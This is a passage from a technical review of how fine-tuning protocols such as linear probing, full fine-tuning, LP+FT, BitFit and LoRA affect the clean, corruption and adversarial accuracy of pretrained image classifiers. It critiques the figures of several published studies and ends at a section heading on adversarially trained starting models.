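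A weakness in the attack probably doesn't explain the fall in adversarial accuracy. Models tend to grow more confident as they train, which can make a cross-entropy attack less effective. That would make the later adversarial accuracies look too high.

Adversarial accuracy fell most steeply on Caltech-256, CUB-200 and Stanford Dogs, as clean accuracy rose its last 10 points. On CIFAR-10 it stayed fairly stable over the last 2 points. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of the tasks. CIFAR-10's categories all appear in the pretraining data, while a model has to learn fine details to tell apart the 200 bird species in CUB-200. They also tried Places365, a collection of about 1.8 million images of scenes, but adversarial accuracy there was about 5%, too low to show a clear trend.

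### Which features does the network learn first?

Li and colleagues attribute the fall in adversarial accuracy to fragile features that the model picks up from the new images. They suggest that the model first learns to use its pretrained features, which they expect to be fairly robust to attacks on the new task. Their toy model doesn't support this account, so the evidence for it must come from experiments.

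There is some theoretical support for the idea that robust features come first. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, studied very wide networks, whose training is simple enough to describe with a formula. The network's output splits into features, each with a number λ that sets how fast the network learns it. With learning rate η, the share of a feature that the network has learned by time t is

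$$1-e^{-\eta\lambda t}$$

If one feature's λ is 100 times another's, the network has learned only about 4.5% of the slower feature by the time it has learned 99% of the faster one. Tsilivis and Kempe found that the robust features mostly had the largest values of λ.

Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023), in *Going Further*, found evidence against this order in ordinary networks. They used two altered versions of CIFAR-10 made by Ilyas and colleagues, one with mostly robust features and one with mostly non-robust features. They trained a network on each version and, throughout training, used it to create attacks on other networks. If networks learned robust features first and fragile ones later, the first network's attacks should have got worse over time and the second's should have improved. Instead, both networks' attacks were most effective partway through training, just after the learning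 rate dropped, and then got worse. Gubri and colleagues think this pattern results from how training moves through the space of possible weights.

The networks in both studies were trained from scratch, so neither study settles what happens to adversarial accuracy during fine-tuning. Gubri and colleagues also measured how well attacks transferred to other networks, which is different from a network's own adversarial accuracy.

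### Weaknesses inherited from ImageNet

The fragile features may come from pretraining instead of the new task. *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness* (Zhang, Sang and colleagues, 2021; a different group from the one that developed TRADES) compared ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch with ones pretrained on ImageNet and then fully fine-tuned. The table gives accuracy in percent. The attack budget is 0.5, apparently half of one of the 255 brightness levels. Alphabet is an artificial dataset of noisy letters, and NICO contains objects in varied settings.

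| Dataset | Clean, from scratch | Clean, fine-tuned | PGD, from scratch | PGD, fine-tuned | AutoAttack, from scratch | AutoAttack, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.6 | 89.8 | 40.2 | 15.7 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| NICO | 81.3 | 94.3 | 53.5 | 28.3 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| Flowers | 61.3 | 92.0 | 56.0 | 27.9 | 3.5 | 11.4 |
| Cars | 74.5 | 81.3 | 53.6 | 18.6 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Food | 74.5 | 78.9 | 28.2 | 22.3 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
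| CIFAR-10 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 57.3 | 1.3 | 18.6 | 0.4 |
| Alphabet | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 2.9 | 99.7 | 0.0 |

Pretraining raised clean accuracy on six of the seven datasets and lowered accuracy under PGD on all seven. But much of the difference under PGD disappears with the stronger attack. On Cars, the advantage of training from scratch shrinks from 35 points to 1, and on Flowers the fine-tuned network is more robust. Zhang and colleagues write that the fine-tuned networks did worse by every criterion, which the Flowers result contradicts. The networks trained from scratch keep an advantage of more than 10 points only on CIFAR-10 and Alphabet, where pretraining added almost nothing to clean accuracy.

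Zhang and colleagues then looked for the source of the weakness. They used only the pretrained network to make a universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools a network when added to almost any image. It also fooled the fine-tuned networks, but had little effect on those trained from scratch. They also tested a pattern made for the finished Alphabet classifier on earlier versions of the same classifier. It worked from the beginning of fine-tuning, which suggests that the weakness was already there.

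Linear probing gives further evidence because it leaves the backbone unchanged and trains only the output layer, which can reweight existing features but can't create new fragile ones. In the same study, linearly probed networks reached at most 10.3% accuracy under PGD. If adversarial accuracy also rises and falls during linear probing, as Li and colleagues report, then new features aren't needed to explain the fall.

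The output layer may be part of the problem. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) compared the usual output layer, which computes weighted sums, with one that chooses the category whose typical features are closest to the image's. Without adversarial training, the distance-based classifier kept much more of its accuracy under a small APGD attack on CIFAR-10. Wang argues that weighted sums react more strongly to small changes in the features, which helps to separate similar categories but also helps an attacker. The comparison used only one kind of attack, so some of the difference could come from gradient masking.

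Li and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell when a model learns which features, and suggest tracking its accuracy on attacked images from both the old task and the new one. Researchers could also build attacks on the pretrained backbone before fine-tuning and try them on every checkpoint. If the weakness is inherited, those attacks should work from the first steps. Another option is to fine-tune on a version of the new dataset with most of its fragile features removed. If adversarial accuracy still fell, those features couldn't be the main cause.

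### Does the choice of pretrained network matter?

Larger networks did better in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Average accuracy under PGD rose from 16.7% for ResNet-18 to 29.6% for WideResNet-101-2, which is about 11 times as large, and clean accuracy rose from 90.2% to 93.0%. Fine-tuned networks tended to lose more of their accuracy under attack when the new images were less like ImageNet's.

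In a more recent comparison, *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, John and Behmanush (2026) fine-tuned three older networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2) on four datasets and concluded that the best choice depends on the data. Their comparison adds little because they report only the lowest and highest adversarial accuracy over attack budgets from 0.001 to 0.5, and include no networks trained from scratch for comparison.

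Some of the reported accuracies also look wrong, so the results aren't a sound basis for choosing a network. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image the same grey. A classifier would then give every image the same answer and get 10% of CIFAR-10 right. The lowest accuracy reported for ResNet-50 under PGD is 23.2%, so the attack must have missed many harmful changes. For MobileNetV2 on MNIST, the lowest accuracy was 69.6% under PGD but 10.2% under the single-step attack, which should be weaker. Several DenseNet results are identical for random noise and the single-step attack.

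### Seven fine-tuning methods compared

Li and colleagues compared seven methods by the area under the Pareto frontier of clean and adversarial accuracy, with a larger area being better. The methods included Compacter, a compressed adapter that builds its weight matrices from much smaller ones, and IA3, which learns multipliers that rescale values inside the network. Attention layers are the parts of a vision transformer that relate image patches to each other.

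| Method | What it changes | Weights updated (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit | Bias terms throughout | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| LoRA | Attention weights | 1.19 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Adapters | Modules at the attention layers | 2.03 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Compacter | Compressed modules in the same places | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
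| IA3 | Scaling of attention and feed-forward values | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | Output layer | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Full fine-tuning | Everything | 100 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Several percentages in the paper don't match these areas. The next table compares each method with the average of all seven on the same dataset.

| Method and dataset | Published difference | Recomputed difference |
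|---|---|---|
| BitFit, CIFAR-10 | +75% | +81.5% |
| BitFit, CIFAR-100 | +81.5% | +75% |
| Compacter, Caltech-256 | +57.5% | +24% |
| Compacter, Stanford Dogs | +24% | +57.5% |
| Full fine-tuning, CIFAR-100 | −20% | −30% |

The first four figures look like two swapped pairs. The second swap matters more because the abstract gives the 57.5% advantage for Caltech-256.

Li and colleagues also write that linear probing and full fine-tuning underperform on all the datasets. Both are below average on every dataset, but they are the two worst methods only on CIFAR-100. Adapters and LoRA do worse than both on Caltech-256, and adapters are the worst method on CUB-200.

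They recommend BitFit for simple tasks and Compacter for complex ones. BitFit is clearly ahead on the two CIFAR datasets, but Compacter leads by only 0.01 on each of the other three. The table doesn't report variation between runs, so these small leads may not be real. By this measure, BitFit is a good choice for all five datasets.

The results also don't fit the paper's explanation very well. The paper groups BitFit with linear probing as methods that change only the periphery of the network, and argues that such methods strike a poor balance. But BitFit changes bias terms throughout the network and does much better than linear probing. Adapters and Compacter change the network in the same places, yet Compacter's area is more than 60% larger on Caltech-256 and more than twice as large on CUB-200.

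The number of updated weights isn't a full explanation either. On Caltech-256 and CUB-200, the three methods that make very small updates inside the network beat the three that make larger ones. This doesn't hold on CIFAR-10, and linear probing updates the fewest weights but does badly. Li and colleagues varied the size of LoRA and adapter updates and found no consistent relation between update size and the final models' robustness.

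Training settings may explain some of the differences. Li and colleagues list learning rates of 0.00001 or less for BitFit and linear probing in the attack experiments, but rates 50 to 200 times higher for the same two methods in a separate experiment on image styles. Unless the lower figures are misprints, linear probing may have scored badly partly because it learned slowly.

The areas also show that the 25% peak on Caltech-256 is only a rough figure. An area can't exceed the highest adversarial accuracy multiplied by the highest clean accuracy, so even with perfect clean accuracy, BitFit would need a peak of about 33% to reach its area of 0.33. Li and colleagues note that BitFit has higher peaks but declines faster.

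All these results are for undefended models at a very small budget. The ranking could change with adversarial training, where *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* reports better results from sparse updates than from LoRA.

### Attacks built on the public model

An attacker may not have the fine-tuned weights but can often download the pretrained model they came from. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) fine-tuned three vision transformers (DINOv2, MAE and MSN) on ImageNet, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning, and attacked each fine-tuned model with images designed to fool its pretrained version.

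The LoRA models classified only 5.0% to 15.6% of the attacked images correctly, while the fully fine-tuned models classified 75.7% to 92.4% correctly. Full fine-tuning had changed the networks enough that most of the old attacks no longer worked. An attacker with the new weights could still build new attacks, so these networks aren't robust. Which method is better depends on what the attacker has. In the tests by Li and colleagues, where the attacker knows the fine-tuned weights, LoRA has a larger area than full fine-tuning on four of the five datasets, but full fine-tuning looks much safer against an attacker with only the public model.

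### Changes of style

Li and colleagues ran the same seven methods on DomainNet, which has photographs, paintings, sketches, clip art, infographics and quick drawings. They fine-tuned each model on one style and tested it on the other five. Accuracy on the other styles rose with clean accuracy and then levelled off, without falling sharply as accuracy under attack did. Full fine-tuning had the highest average peak accuracy, at 73%, and linear probing the lowest, at 61%.

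The paper concludes that the two kinds of robustness depend on different mechanisms. That may be right, but DomainNet tests accuracy under changes of style, not corruption, and the paper leaves corrupted images to future work.

### Stopping early

If adversarial accuracy peaks early, an engineer can keep a model from near the peak. This gives up some clean accuracy, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose the Caltech-256 model has a clean accuracy of 80% and an adversarial accuracy of 25% at step 400, and 90% and 10% at the end. (The 80% is invented.) If an attacker alters a share q of the images, the two models' overall accuracies are

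$$\text{early: }80-55q\qquad\text{final: }90-80q$$

The early model does better only when the attacker alters more than 40% of the images. Stopping early would help less on CIFAR-10, where adversarial accuracy changes little near the end of fine-tuning.

*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) explains that choosing a checkpoint by its test score leaks information about the test set. The paper studied adversarial training, where stopping early made the standard PGD method perform as well as TRADES. Its validation results closely followed its test results, so a validation set should work for choosing the checkpoint.

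Early stopping has also helped ordinary training in at least one extreme case. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) trained bird classifiers on 20 images and attacked them by changing the lighting. It stopped each run when error under attack was lowest on held-out images. Ordinary training reached 70.9% adversarial accuracy, compared with 66.5% for adversarial training. With more data, adversarial training had the higher adversarial accuracy.

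But early stopping can't replace a defence. Tsilivis and Kempe found that even a classifier using only the robust features of an ordinary model isn't robust.

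## How do linear probing, full fine-tuning and their combination compare?

Linear probing, full fine-tuning and their combination (LP+FT) can start from the same pretrained weights, but they change the backbone by very different amounts. None of them gives the best clean, corruption and adversarial accuracy on every task. The best choice seems to depend largely on how well the pretrained features suit the new images.

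### How a new output layer distorts old features

Kumar and colleagues explain feature distortion with a linear model, in which a matrix B turns an image x into features and a head v turns the features into a score. For one training example with label y and a squared loss, the gradient for the backbone is

$$\nabla_B L=-2\,(y-v^\top Bx)\,v\,x^\top$$

A head with random weights makes large errors, so the term in brackets is large and training changes the backbone a lot. But every change is a multiple of $x^\top$, so if a direction $u$ is orthogonal to all the training images, $x^\top u=0$ and the features for $u$ don't change. Meanwhile, the head, which is used for every image, adjusts to the features that did change.

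A small example shows the damage. Suppose the correct output is 3x₁ + 3x₂, and pretraining has already found the feature x₁ + x₂, which only needs multiplying by 3. The model is v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), with b₁ = b₂ = 1. The training data cover only the x₁ direction, so a single example, (1, 0) with label 3, can stand for all of them. Full fine-tuning in very small steps changes the weights at the rates

$$\frac{dv}{dt}=2b_1(3-vb_1)\qquad\frac{db_1}{dt}=2v(3-vb_1)\qquad\frac{db_2}{dt}=0$$

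It follows that v² − b₁² stays constant, which determines where training ends.

| Head at the start | Head at the end | b₁ at the end | b₂ at the end | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.59 | 1.88 | 1 | 3.00 | 1.59 |
| 1 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1 | 3.00 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 2.20 | 1.36 | 1 | 3.00 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The correct output is 3 in both of the last two columns. Every model fits the training example, but the further the head starts from 3, the worse the model does on (0, 1). Stopping early wouldn't help, because a head that starts at 0 rises only to 1.59.

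Linear probing keeps b₁ and b₂ fixed and finds v = 3, which is correct everywhere. The argument for LP+FT is that full fine-tuning starting from this head changes nothing, because the training error is already zero.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for linear models. If the pretrained features are good enough, full fine-tuning has an error on directions outside the training data that stays above a fixed bound throughout training. The bound grows with the alignment error of the starting head $v_0$, compared with the correct head $v_\star$:

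$$\varphi^2=\left|(v_0^\top v_\star)^2-(v_\star^\top v_\star)^2\right|$$

They also prove that full fine-tuning does better than probing on in-distribution data when the features are imperfect, because probing can't correct them.

Their proof for LP+FT is much weaker because it assumes perfect features, in which case probing alone solves the task and the fine-tuning stage does nothing. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) proves that LP+FT does at least as well as full fine-tuning when several parties train a model without pooling their data, but it also assumes perfect features.

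### Evidence for and against the theory

Kumar and colleagues compared the three protocols on six training datasets and ten test sets drawn from different sources than the training data, such as satellite photographs of another continent. None of the test sets was a benchmark of common corruptions.

| Protocol | Average in-distribution accuracy (%) | Average accuracy under shift (%) |
|---|---|---|
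| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| LP+FT | 85.7 | 68.9 |

LP+FT has the best average on both. Full fine-tuning still had a lower average when the researchers used the shifted images to choose its learning rate and stopping point, which raised it to only 61.3%.

Direct measurements of the features give weaker support for the linear theory. Living-17, one of the datasets, has 17 groups of animals, and its shifted test set contains different types from the training set, such as brown bears instead of black bears. On this dataset, full fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The in-distribution features moved only 13% further, which is a small difference given that, in the linear theory, features in directions that the training data miss don't move at all. LP+FT moved the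 two sets by only 0.0011 and 0.0009.

The theory also requires good pretrained features and a large shift. When Kumar and colleagues used a worse pretrained network on Living-17, full fine-tuning was 71% accurate on the shifted images and linear probing was 66% accurate. On CIFAR-10.1, which closely resembles CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning was almost 10 points more accurate than linear probing.

That condition may explain why Li and colleagues found the opposite on DomainNet, where probing did worst on unfamiliar styles and full fine-tuning did best. They used a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, whereas Kumar and colleagues chose CLIP for DomainNet because pretraining on ImageNet alone didn't give good enough features for its drawings.

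CLIP models provide counter-evidence too. In *Lipsum-FT*, Nam, Heo and Lee (2024) fine-tuned a CLIP vision transformer on DomainNet photographs and found that features moved more for images in other styles than for photographs, the reverse of the prediction. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% on photographs and fell from 56.9% to 50.6% on sketches. A random head can't have caused this fall, because the starting head came from CLIP's text encoder and already classified the images fairly well. They found that models lost more of their accuracy under shift the more fine-tuning had disturbed the match between CLIP's image and text features.

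Starting from a good head therefore does not guarantee a smaller loss. In ImageNet-RIB, LP+FT also lost about half as much as full fine-tuning with the ImageNet-21K model, but almost exactly as much with the LAION-2B model.

### Large heads and missing features

Later theory has found another way in which probing may protect the features. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, approximate the change in an image's features φ(x) during a short period of fine-tuning by

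$$\Delta\phi(x)=\eta\sum_i\Theta(x,x_i)\,V_0^\top\delta_i$$

Here η is the learning rate, Θ measures how strongly training on example $x_i$ affects x, $V_0$ is the starting head, and $\delta_i$ is the gap between the correct label and the predicted probabilities. Probing makes the gaps smaller, as Kumar and colleagues said, but it also makes the head's norm much larger. On one dataset, it grew from 0.95 to 24.8.

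With a larger head, the same change in the features has a much larger effect on the scores, so the network can fit the training data while changing the features less. When Tomihari and Sato enlarged the head artificially, the features almost always changed less. They tested only a language model on text, so nobody has shown that the size of the head matters as much for image classifiers.

A large head also makes predictions overconfident, which can weaken a PGD attack that uses cross-entropy. Attacks on an LP+FT model should therefore include AutoAttack's scale-independent loss.

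*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) shows that LP+FT can go wrong when the new task needs a feature that the pretrained model lacks. Linear probing chooses the weights on the existing features that best make up for the missing one. Those weights become wrong once fine-tuning starts to learn the new feature, and in the paper's setting LP+FT never reaches zero error on new data.

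They prove that a different procedure, training the head much faster than the backbone throughout, learns the missing feature while preserving the old ones. The proof covers a two-layer network with random inputs, orthogonal features, and a head that learns infinitely faster than the backbone. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita (2026) reaches the related conclusion that smaller starting weights in the earlier layers let a simple linear network both reuse and refine its features.

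Branson and colleagues used a mild version of this procedure for their bird classifier, setting the head's learning rate to ten times the backbone's. Kumar and colleagues tried the same ratio on Living-17 and compared it with other ways of protecting the features. Accuracy on the shifted images was 77.7% with full fine-tuning, 80.4% with the faster head, 80.0% with a penalty for changing the backbone's weights, and 82.6% with LP+FT. This isn't a strong test of Boursier and Flammarion's theory, though, because the backbone was pretrained on ImageNet, the source of Living-17's photographs, and so probably lacked few of the features it needed.

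### Three accuracies on three tasks

Trivedi and colleagues tested the protocols on corrupted images, attacked images and natural shifts, using CIFAR-10, Living-17 and sketches from DomainNet. For CIFAR-10 and Living-17, they started with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet with MoCo-v2, a method that learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same image. For the sketches, they started with CLIP's ResNet-50, pretrained on 400 million images with captions. They averaged the results over three runs, and also measured calibration and the detection of unfamiliar images.

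The last column shows how similar the adapted features are to the pretrained ones, measured by centred kernel alignment, where 1 means the two sets have the same structure. The other columns are percentages.

| Task | Protocol | Clean | Natural shift | 15 corruptions | Adversarial | Feature similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LP | 91.4 | 81.9 | 69.1 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | FT | 95.4 | 87.5 | 74.3 | 2.3 | 0.68 |
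| CIFAR-10 | LP+FT | 94.4 | 86.8 | 69.2 | 0.2 | 0.79 |
| Living-17 | LP | 95.2 | 81.2 | 70.1 | 23.5 | 1.00 |
| Living-17 | FT | 95.2 | 71.7 | 70.1 | 15.6 | 0.78 |
| Living-17 | LP+FT | 96.4 | 82.6 | 74.3 | 21.4 | 0.99 |
| DomainNet sketches | LP | 89.1 | 80.1 | 60.2 | 17.7 | 1.00 |
| DomainNet sketches | FT | 76.1 | 45.2 | 51.9 | 41.6 | 0.61 |
| DomainNet sketches | LP+FT | 89.9 | 79.9 | 63.4 | 19.3 | 0.92 |

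On CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning scores highest on all three main measures. The pretrained features apparently had to change a lot, perhaps because CIFAR-10's images are so much smaller than ImageNet's, and preserving them did more harm than good. LP+FT is only 1 point below full fine-tuning in clean accuracy but 5 points below it in corruption accuracy.

On Living-17, LP+FT has the highest clean and corruption accuracy and hardly changes the features. Linear probing and full fine-tuning tie on both measures, but linear probing's adversarial accuracy is 8 points higher. Testing only on clean and corrupted images would not reveal this difference.

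Trivedi and colleagues also rank the protocols on each measure and average the ranks over the three tasks. Full fine-tuning has the best average rank for adversarial accuracy, but ranks don't show how large the differences are. On CIFAR-10 it ranks first with an adversarial accuracy of 2.3%, so the model misclassifies almost every attacked image.

The protocols rank in nearly the same order on the 10 dissimilar corruptions. Full fine-tuning leads on CIFAR-10 with 75.5%, against 67.9% for LP+FT, and LP+FT leads on Living-17 with 76.7%, against 73.8% for probing. The DomainNet result is unclear because the main table lists 27.4% for full fine-tuning on the dissimilar corruptions, but an appendix labels the same figures as accuracy on corrupted photographs, which would combine a corruption with a change of style.

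The paper has small faults besides its odd attack budget of 2/225. Some of the DomainNet calibration figures appear under different columns in different tables, so they aren't safe to use. The clean, corruption and adversarial accuracies are consistent across the tables.

### The odd result on sketches

On DomainNet, full fine-tuning has by far the lowest clean accuracy and by far the highest adversarial accuracy. Under attack, it still correctly classifies about 55% of the images it classified correctly without the attack, compared with 20% for linear probing and 21% for the combination (LP+FT).

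The low clean accuracy of full fine-tuning may be partly due to the training settings. Kumar and colleagues also started from CLIP's ResNet-50 and reached 84.5% with full fine-tuning on DomainNet sketches, while their probing result (89.4%) was almost the same as Trivedi and colleagues' (89.1%). Kumar and colleagues tried six learning rates and trained for 50 passes through the data. Trivedi and colleagues trained for 20 passes, and their learning rate for full fine-tuning was a thousand times the one they used in the second stage of LP+FT.

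One possible reason for the high adversarial accuracy is that full fine-tuning destroyed fragile features that CLIP had learned in pretraining. Full fine-tuning moved the features more than 40 times as far on DomainNet as on any other dataset in Kumar and colleagues' comparison. The fine-tuned network may therefore resemble the ones that Zhang, Sang and colleagues trained from scratch. Those networks had an advantage under PGD but lost much of it under AutoAttack.

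Another possible reason is that the images are sketches. A network that relies on bold outlines may be hard to fool by changing each pixel value by two levels out of 255. If so, the same procedure should give a lower adversarial accuracy on DomainNet's photographs.

The attack may also have failed, because ten-step PGD can miss many harmful changes, especially when the model is overconfident, and full fine-tuning gave the worst-calibrated of the three models. However, when Trivedi and colleagues repeated full fine-tuning with AugMix, the model was much better calibrated and its adversarial accuracy rose further, to 48.0%, so overconfidence is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

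AutoAttack would be a better test of all three DomainNet models, since overconfidence and masked gradients affect it less. If full fine-tuning's 41.6% fell to about the level of the other two models under AutoAttack, there would be no robustness advantage to explain. Until someone runs that test, the result is poor evidence that full fine-tuning makes a model robust.

Even if the figure is right, the fully fine-tuned model is rarely the better choice. It would classify more images correctly than the LP+FT model only if an attacker altered more than about 38% of them.

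### Digits next to photographs

LP+FT protects the features but isn't always the most robust method, so Trivedi and colleagues argue that feature distortion can't be the only problem. They also blame simplicity bias, the tendency of models to rely on simple features over complex ones. Following earlier work, they call a feature simple if a boundary made of only a few straight pieces can separate the categories using that feature.

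They tested the protocols for this bias with examples that each join a CIFAR-10 picture to a handwritten digit from MNIST. The picture determines the label, but in 95%, 99% or 100% of training examples the digit matches the category, so that a bird, for example, appears with a 2. A network can then do well by reading the digit, which is much easier than recognising the bird.

For the tests below, the researchers replaced the CIFAR-10 pictures with similar ones from the STL10 dataset. They tested each model with digits that followed the training pattern and then with random digits, which match that pattern by chance 10% of the time. All figures are accuracies in percent.

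| Protocol | Usual digits, 95% | Usual digits, 99% | Usual digits, 100% | Random digits, 95% | Random digits, 99% | Random digits, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 91.6 | 93.9 | 95.1 | 79.1 | 78.6 | 77.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 98.1 | 99.3 | 97.9 | 60.2 | 36.3 | 27.0 |
| LP+FT | 97.9 | 94.8 | 95.9 | 84.2 | 78.1 | 75.5 |
| Training from scratch | 91.2 | 96.0 | 94.4 | 18.2 | 12.0 | 10.6 |

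The network trained from scratch relies almost entirely on the digit. Full fine-tuning starts with features that can recognise a bird, but comes to depend on the digit as the match becomes more reliable. At a 99% match, its accuracy drops by 63 points when the digits are random. Linear probing loses far less accuracy because it can't adapt the backbone to the digits.

LP+FT does best on test images with random digits when the digit matches the label in 95% of training examples. The other 5% penalise a model that relies only on the digit, so fine-tuning can improve the features for pictures. At 99% and 100%, fine-tuning after probing makes the model slightly more dependent on digits than probing alone does.

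The experiment clearly shows that full fine-tuning can discard useful features in favour of a shortcut. It is weaker evidence about adversarial robustness, because the researchers didn't attack these models. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that full fine-tuning also learned shortcuts on the DomainNet sketches, which would explain its poor clean accuracy. But they also argue that simple features make a model easier to attack, and the fully fine-tuned model had the highest adversarial accuracy. Both claims are consistent with that result only if the attack was too weak or some shortcuts are hard to attack.

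### Three harder linear probes

If the head relies on a simple feature after probing, fine-tuning tends to strengthen that feature. Trivedi and colleagues therefore changed the probing stage to discourage the head from relying on simple features. The backbone stays frozen during this stage, so the changes add little computation.

Their virtual adversarial probe looks for a small change δ to an image's features h that most alters the head's predictions p, and penalises the difference:

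$$\min_g\;CE\left(g(h),y\right)+\alpha\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}KL\left[p(g(h))\,\|\,p(g(h+\delta))\right]$$

Here g is the head, CE is the cross-entropy loss, KL measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, and α sets the strength of the penalty. This is much like TRADES, except that it changes the features instead of the pixels.

The uncertainty-driven probe changes the features in the way that makes the head least certain, measured by the entropy of its predicted probabilities. Training on these changed features should leave a wider margin around the boundary between categories. The averaged probe, or soup, trains 5, 10 or 20 sparse heads together and averages their weights. The hope is that different heads will rely on different features.

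With random digits, fine-tuning from these probes gave at least 2 points more accuracy than ordinary LP+FT. Using the uncertainty-driven method only during fine-tuning was up to 4% worse than using it during probing.

The gains on real images were smaller. Each cell gives clean, corruption and adversarial accuracy in percent, after the fine-tuning stage.

| Probe before fine-tuning | CIFAR-10 | Living-17 | DomainNet sketches |
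|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 / 69.2 / 0.2 | 96.4 / 74.3 / 21.4 | 89.9 / 63.4 / 19.3 |
| Virtual adversarial | 96.1 / 74.4 / 0.3 | 96.5 / 74.3 / 22.2 | 90.5 / 64.7 / 19.4 |
| Uncertainty-driven | 94.4 / 70.3 / 0.04 | 96.4 / 74.5 / 21.6 | 90.3 / 64.1 / 17.8 |
| Averaged | 94.7 / 70.3 / 0.01 | 96.1 / 74.6 / 18.6 | 90.5 / 63.9 / 19.5 |

The one large improvement is on CIFAR-10, where the virtual adversarial probe raises LP+FT's corruption accuracy by 5.2 points. This only brings it level with the 74.3% from full fine-tuning alone. Most of the other differences are around a point or less, and the tables don't report variation between runs.

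None of the probes improves adversarial accuracy much. They make the head less sensitive to small changes in the features, but they don't stop a small change in the pixels from causing a large change in the features. Only training the backbone could do that, but the fine-tuning stage trains it on ordinary images.

On Living-17, the averaged probe traded a little clean accuracy for adversarial accuracy. Before fine-tuning, using 20 heads lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.0% and raised adversarial accuracy from 23.5% to 25.8%. Fine-tuning then raised clean accuracy to 95.9% but lowered adversarial accuracy to 17.8%.

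### Augmentation in each stage

Augmentation had a larger effect than the choice of probe. An earlier paper, *Exploring the Design of Adaptation Protocols for Improved Generalization* (Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan, 2022), compared ways of combining augmentation with the protocols on CIFAR-10. It used the same kind of MoCo-v2 network and measured accuracy on the 15 standard corruptions, but didn't test adversarial attacks. The table shows its results with AugMix.

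| Probing stage | Fine-tuning stage | Clean (%) | STL10 (%) | Corruption (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain | 95.6 | 84.4 | 74.7 |
| None | AugMix | 96.1 | 86.3 | 81.4 |
| Plain | Plain | 94.6 | 86.6 | 69.0 |
| AugMix | Plain | 94.5 | 86.6 | 71.4 |
| Plain | AugMix | 95.3 | 89.1 | 78.3 |
| Virtual adversarial | Plain | 96.1 | 89.1 | 74.4 |
| Virtual adversarial | AugMix | 96.4 | 91.3 | 81.4 |

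AugMix raises the corruption accuracy of linear probing followed by fine-tuning (LP+FT) by 9.3 points when applied in the fine-tuning stage, but by only 2.4 when applied in the probing stage. This makes sense because a frozen backbone can't learn to ignore AugMix's image alterations. Using a virtual adversarial probe and then fine-tuning with AugMix matches the best corruption accuracy of full fine-tuning and scores 5 points higher than it on STL10.

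The type of augmentation also matters. CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another and mixes their labels, lowered clean accuracy to 91.7% and corruption accuracy to 66.6% when used in the fine-tuning stage of LP+FT. RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen transformations, worked about as well as AugMix. One RandAugment result is unreliable, because the paper reports the same corruption, calibration and anomaly-detection scores for probing with RandAugment whether or not fine-tuning followed.

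Some of AugMix's benefit may be specific to these corruptions, since it helped less on the 10 dissimilar ones in Mintun and colleagues' tests.

In their 2023 paper, Trivedi and colleagues also attacked models that they had fine-tuned on the DomainNet sketches with AugMix.

| Protocol | Clean (%) | Corruption (%) | Adversarial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 76.1 | 51.9 | 41.6 |
| Full fine-tuning with AugMix | 82.5 | 59.1 | 48.0 |
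| LP+FT | 89.9 | 63.4 | 19.3 |
| LP+FT, with AugMix in the fine-tuning stage | 90.5 | 66.7 | 26.0 |

AugMix raised all three accuracies under both protocols. The adversarial gains of 6 to 7 points were measured with the same short PGD attack, so they may shrink under a stronger one. If they don't disappear, part of the apparent trade-off on this task came from the training recipe rather than a limit on what the network could learn.

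## Does an adversarially trained starting model help?

The classifiers in the last three sections started from ordinary pretrained networks. An engineer can instead start from a robust model, meaning one adversarially trained on ImageNet. This may raise clean accuracy on the new task, and the evidence for that is strongest on small, low-resolution images. Some adversarial accuracy also carries over, even without adversarial training on the new task, but mostly when adaptation leaves the backbone almost unchanged.

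### Clean accuracy on the new task

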